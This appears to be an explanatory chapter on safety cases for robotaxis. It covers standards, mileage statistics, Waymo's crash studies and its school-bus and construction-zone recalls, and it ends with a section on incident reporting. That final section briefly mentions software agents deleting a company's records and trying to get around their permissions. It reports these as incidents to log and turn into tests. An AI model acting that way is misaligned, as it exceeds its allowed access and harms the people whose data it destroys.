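Every safeguard leaves some risk, so someone has to decide whether a product may go on sale and, later, whether it may stay in use. The decision is easier to defend if the company has already written down what evidence it must have and what would make it stop. A robotaxi company could require evidence on every hazard before it opens in a city, start there with a few cars, and agree in advance to stop driving on motorways if any car enters a closed lane. Managers who set that rule only after the first incident will be weighing it against a launch date.

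### A safety case for one hazard

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Bloomfield and Rushby place it at the end of the engineering process, after hazard analysis and testing. It helps someone decide whether to let the system operate, and gives outsiders something specific to challenge.

Suppose a company wants to show that its robotaxis will wrongly pass a stopped school bus less than once in 100,000 encounters. American drivers generally have to stop while a bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The company argues that a car can wrongly pass a bus only if it fails to recognise the bus, fails to stop or moves off too soon.

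| Supporting claim | Evidence | A reviewer's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped bus in time | It missed none of 3,000 recorded buses | Do the recordings include rain, dusk and buses just over a hill? |
| It then stops | Track tests at several speeds | Did the testers try wet roads, or lights that start flashing late? |
| It stays stopped until the bus has finished | 200 supervised encounters on the road | Which other features can make the car move? Did the tests use the software that the company is about to release? |

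The test in the first row also included too few buses to support the company's claim. Missing none of 3,000 shows only that the true miss rate is probably below one in 1,000. If the fleet meets 500 stopped buses each school day, it could still miss one every two school days. Supporting the claim would take about 300,000 recordings without a miss, so the company has to collect more evidence, claim less or add another safeguard.

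The list of causes may also be incomplete. For example, a remote assistant could wrongly tell the car to proceed, which none of the three supporting claims covers. Such gaps deserve most of a reviewer's time. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check software against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements or the analysis behind them.

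Machine learning also makes safety harder to check. The National Academies explain that nobody can specify exactly what counts as a car in an image, so engineers have to rely on testing. A company writes its safety case to get approval, which is a good reason to have someone outside the launch team look for evidence against it.

### What the standards ask for

Four documents cover most of what a safety case for an automated road vehicle needs.

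| Document | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Find the hazards that malfunctioning electronics could cause, rate each by severity, exposure and how well a driver could control it, and develop the riskiest parts most strictly | Harm that occurs when everything works as designed |
| ISO 21448 | Look for harm from the limits of the intended design, such as a camera that low sun can dazzle, and from foreseeable misuse | Malfunctions, and a figure for acceptable risk |
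| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for AI components, check their training and test data, and monitor them in use | A required accuracy, or a single approved way to test |
| UL 4600 | Write a safety case for the whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and use | Pass marks and compulsory road tests |

Uber's one-second hold on braking shows why ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, is not enough. The software did what its engineers intended, so the hold fell under ISO 21448. The unstable labels would also fall under ISO/PAS 8800. UL 4600 combines the work done under the other three by requiring evidence and reasoning for each safety claim. But a company could follow all four and still choose too low a safety target, because none of them sets an acceptable number of deaths.

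The United Nations regulation of June 2026 on automated driving systems takes a similar approach. Under its drafts, manufacturers would need a safety case, an audited safety management system, and reports from vehicles in use. The United States does not approve vehicles under UN regulations. Manufacturers there have traditionally certified their own vehicles, and NHTSA has acted afterwards through investigations and recalls. States control permits and traffic enforcement. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that by June 2026 California had adopted rules that let police issue citations to companies operating driverless cars.

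### How many miles would prove it

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate per mile is about 3/n. This limit is the rate r at which the fleet would have only a 5% chance of no deaths in n miles. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n when r is small.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for RAND, a US research institute. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to do this. If one death occurred, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total.

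A fleet of cars twice as safe as human drivers would often fail a test that required driving 275 million miles without a death. It would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only about a 22% chance of passing.

A major software change makes the problem worse, because the earlier miles are evidence about the old version. If a fleet has driven 20 million miles without a death on its current release, the upper limit on its death rate is 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. The older miles are still useful evidence if the change affects only the passengers' screen, but they are much weaker evidence if it affects how the car predicts other people's movements. A safety case should therefore list the tests the company must repeat after each kind of change.

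### Waymo's crash record

Statistics on less severe crashes build up much faster. In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a difference of 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). According to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), the comparison covers 271 million driverless miles, and the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

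Two months earlier, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had published an independent study, which TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) summarises. In the table below, the rates for Waymo's own study are calculated from its published totals.

| | Waymo's study | The institute's study |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 271 million miles | About 50 million miles |
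| Outcome | Crashes that caused an injury | Crashes |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | About 0.7 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | About 3.8 | 4.06 |
| Reduction | 82% | 68% |

The institute's figures imply about 64 crashes, which puts the true rate between 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles if chance is the only source of error, so luck does not explain its result. But the two studies' human crash rates are almost equal, even though one counts only crashes with injuries. The studies must therefore differ in their locations, definitions or adjustments, and comparing a rate from one with a rate from the other would be misleading.

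The main criticism of the human average is that it includes crashes involving drunk drivers and old cars. That makes it a fair measure of the driving robotaxis replace, but a low standard for a new car with no human driver. Results may also vary by location, and CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Some of the reduction in injuries may come from these empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. The fleet also drives almost two miles for each mile it carries someone, so an 82% reduction per mile driven is only about a 64% reduction per passenger mile, compared with people who drive themselves.

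Crash counts also leave out other kinds of harm. Maxwell describes a CNN investigation that found hundreds of reported incidents, including cars obstructing emergency crews and close calls with schoolchildren and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, but neither study counts the harm done when a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance.

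On this evidence, Waymo's cars very probably crash less often than human drivers where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because 271 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's requirement even with no deaths.

### The school bus recall

Waymo's average safety record was already good in 2025, when a software update made its cars start driving past stopped school buses. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a courtesy feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. The update, released on 20 August, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

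The courtesy feature had a dormant fault, which the new predictions activated. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and by 17 November it had installed the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles. Its cars received 12 citations and hit nobody.

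Root-cause analysis means asking why an event happened until the team finds a cause it can permanently fix. The car moved because the new predictions led it to calculate that it was blocking the bus. But it is more useful to ask why making way for the bus could ever take priority over waiting for children. Waymo's repair removed that priority. If the company had only adjusted the predictions, a later update could have triggered the same fault.

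A regression test checks that a new release has not broken something that used to work. The team could replay recorded school bus stops on every release and count how often the car leaves early. It should also inject the original error, by making the software calculate that the car is blocking the bus, and check that the car still waits. The tests also need to cover the opposite mistake, because a car that stops for every parked bus will block traffic. The hardest case is a fire engine coming up behind a car that has stopped for children, and the team has to decide what the car should do before it can write the test.

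Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last repair. During that time, Waymo could have kept its cars off school bus routes at the start and end of the school day. The repair may also have been incomplete, since the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars continued to pass its buses after the update. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

### The construction zone recalls

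In June 2026, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote, gives the dates and causes up to June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describe what happened in the autumn.

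| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active work | Restricted freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | | Installed new software and resumed freeway driving from 25 June |
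| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped freeway rides in all its markets within days |
| 19 November | | Filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo found two reasons why its cars had entered freeway construction zones in the spring. The cars sometimes failed to recognise the zone, and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June software addressed both problems, and also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This is useful because the car does not have to be certain before it slows down. Waymo also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

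The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, so the June repair was not enough. Nobody has published how many closures the cars encountered, so it is unclear whether they had become better or worse at avoiding them. Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on two days, so several cars were probably making the same mistake at the same roadworks. A company can limit such clusters by warning the whole fleet as soon as one car enters a closed lane.

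On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates one entry by three cars to 5 November. It is unclear whether this is the event that the recall dates to 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries. Its remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. On the same day it filed a second recall, for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault it had already repaired.

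Before it lifts the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If it asked for 95% confidence that a car enters no more than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would have to show that its cars had encountered about 3,000 varied closures without entering any. Waymo can collect some of this evidence safely because it is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

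### Whether a good average excuses a preventable failure

Waymo answered criticism of the recalls by pointing to its crash record, and a serious argument supports this reply. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND study, Kalra and Groves calculated that releasing self-driving cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Someone who judges by total harm could therefore accept a few cars entering construction zones if the fleet prevented many more crashes elsewhere.

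Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that being safer than human drivers on average does not make a self-driving car safe enough. The average can hide a transfer of risk to particular people, such as road workers or children getting off a bus, who may never use the service. A clean record also does not excuse a human driver who passes a stopped school bus. And if a good average excused every fault, a company whose cars were already much safer than human drivers would have little reason to fix the faults that remained.

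In practice the two views often lead to the same decision, because a company can usually restrict the dangerous activity without stopping everything else. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles in two weeks. By Waymo's figures, having humans drive those miles instead would cause about 31 more injury crashes. If avoiding school buses shifts only 3% of the miles to human drivers, it would cause about one more. A person who counts only total harm might still prefer the restriction, since it protects children while engineers work on the problem.

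Waymo's decision on the school buses was closer to Koopman's view. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally and still chose to recall the software. The two views lead to different decisions when the only remedy is to withdraw the whole service. The crashes that the service prevents deserve little weight when the company knows the fault and could easily avoid it, but much more when the fault is very rare and nobody can yet isolate it.

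### Who has to report an incident

A company that waits for an injury before it acts will learn slowly. If one in 1,000 illegal passings of a school bus injures a child, the company has about 1,000 chances to find the fault for each injury. But near-miss reports can make a careful company look worse than one that records little. Aviation reduces this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. Arizona legislators proposed making robotaxi companies report near misses, but Maxwell notes that the bill failed to advance.

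Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance, which lets outsiders look for patterns across companies. But the requirement covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

Voice assistants have no equivalent system. American law requires manufacturers to tell the consumer-safety regulator about defects that could create a substantial hazard, but it is unclear how this applies to dangerous advice from a speaker that works normally. The European Union's product-safety rules require reports of accidents that cause death or serious harm to health. They would not have covered the penny challenge, because the girl did not try it. The public learned of that case because her mother posted about it online.

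Reporting is weakest for ordinary mistakes by software agents. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires their developers to report critical safety incidents, but it focuses on catastrophic risks and would not normally cover an agent that deletes a small company's records. A company can still log deletions that a limit blocked, actions that users reversed and attempts by an agent to get around its permissions, and turn each entry into a regression test.

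Sharing such records would help others too. A prompt public report of the earlier data loss at Railway could have given PocketOS time to remove the token or copy its backups elsewhere.
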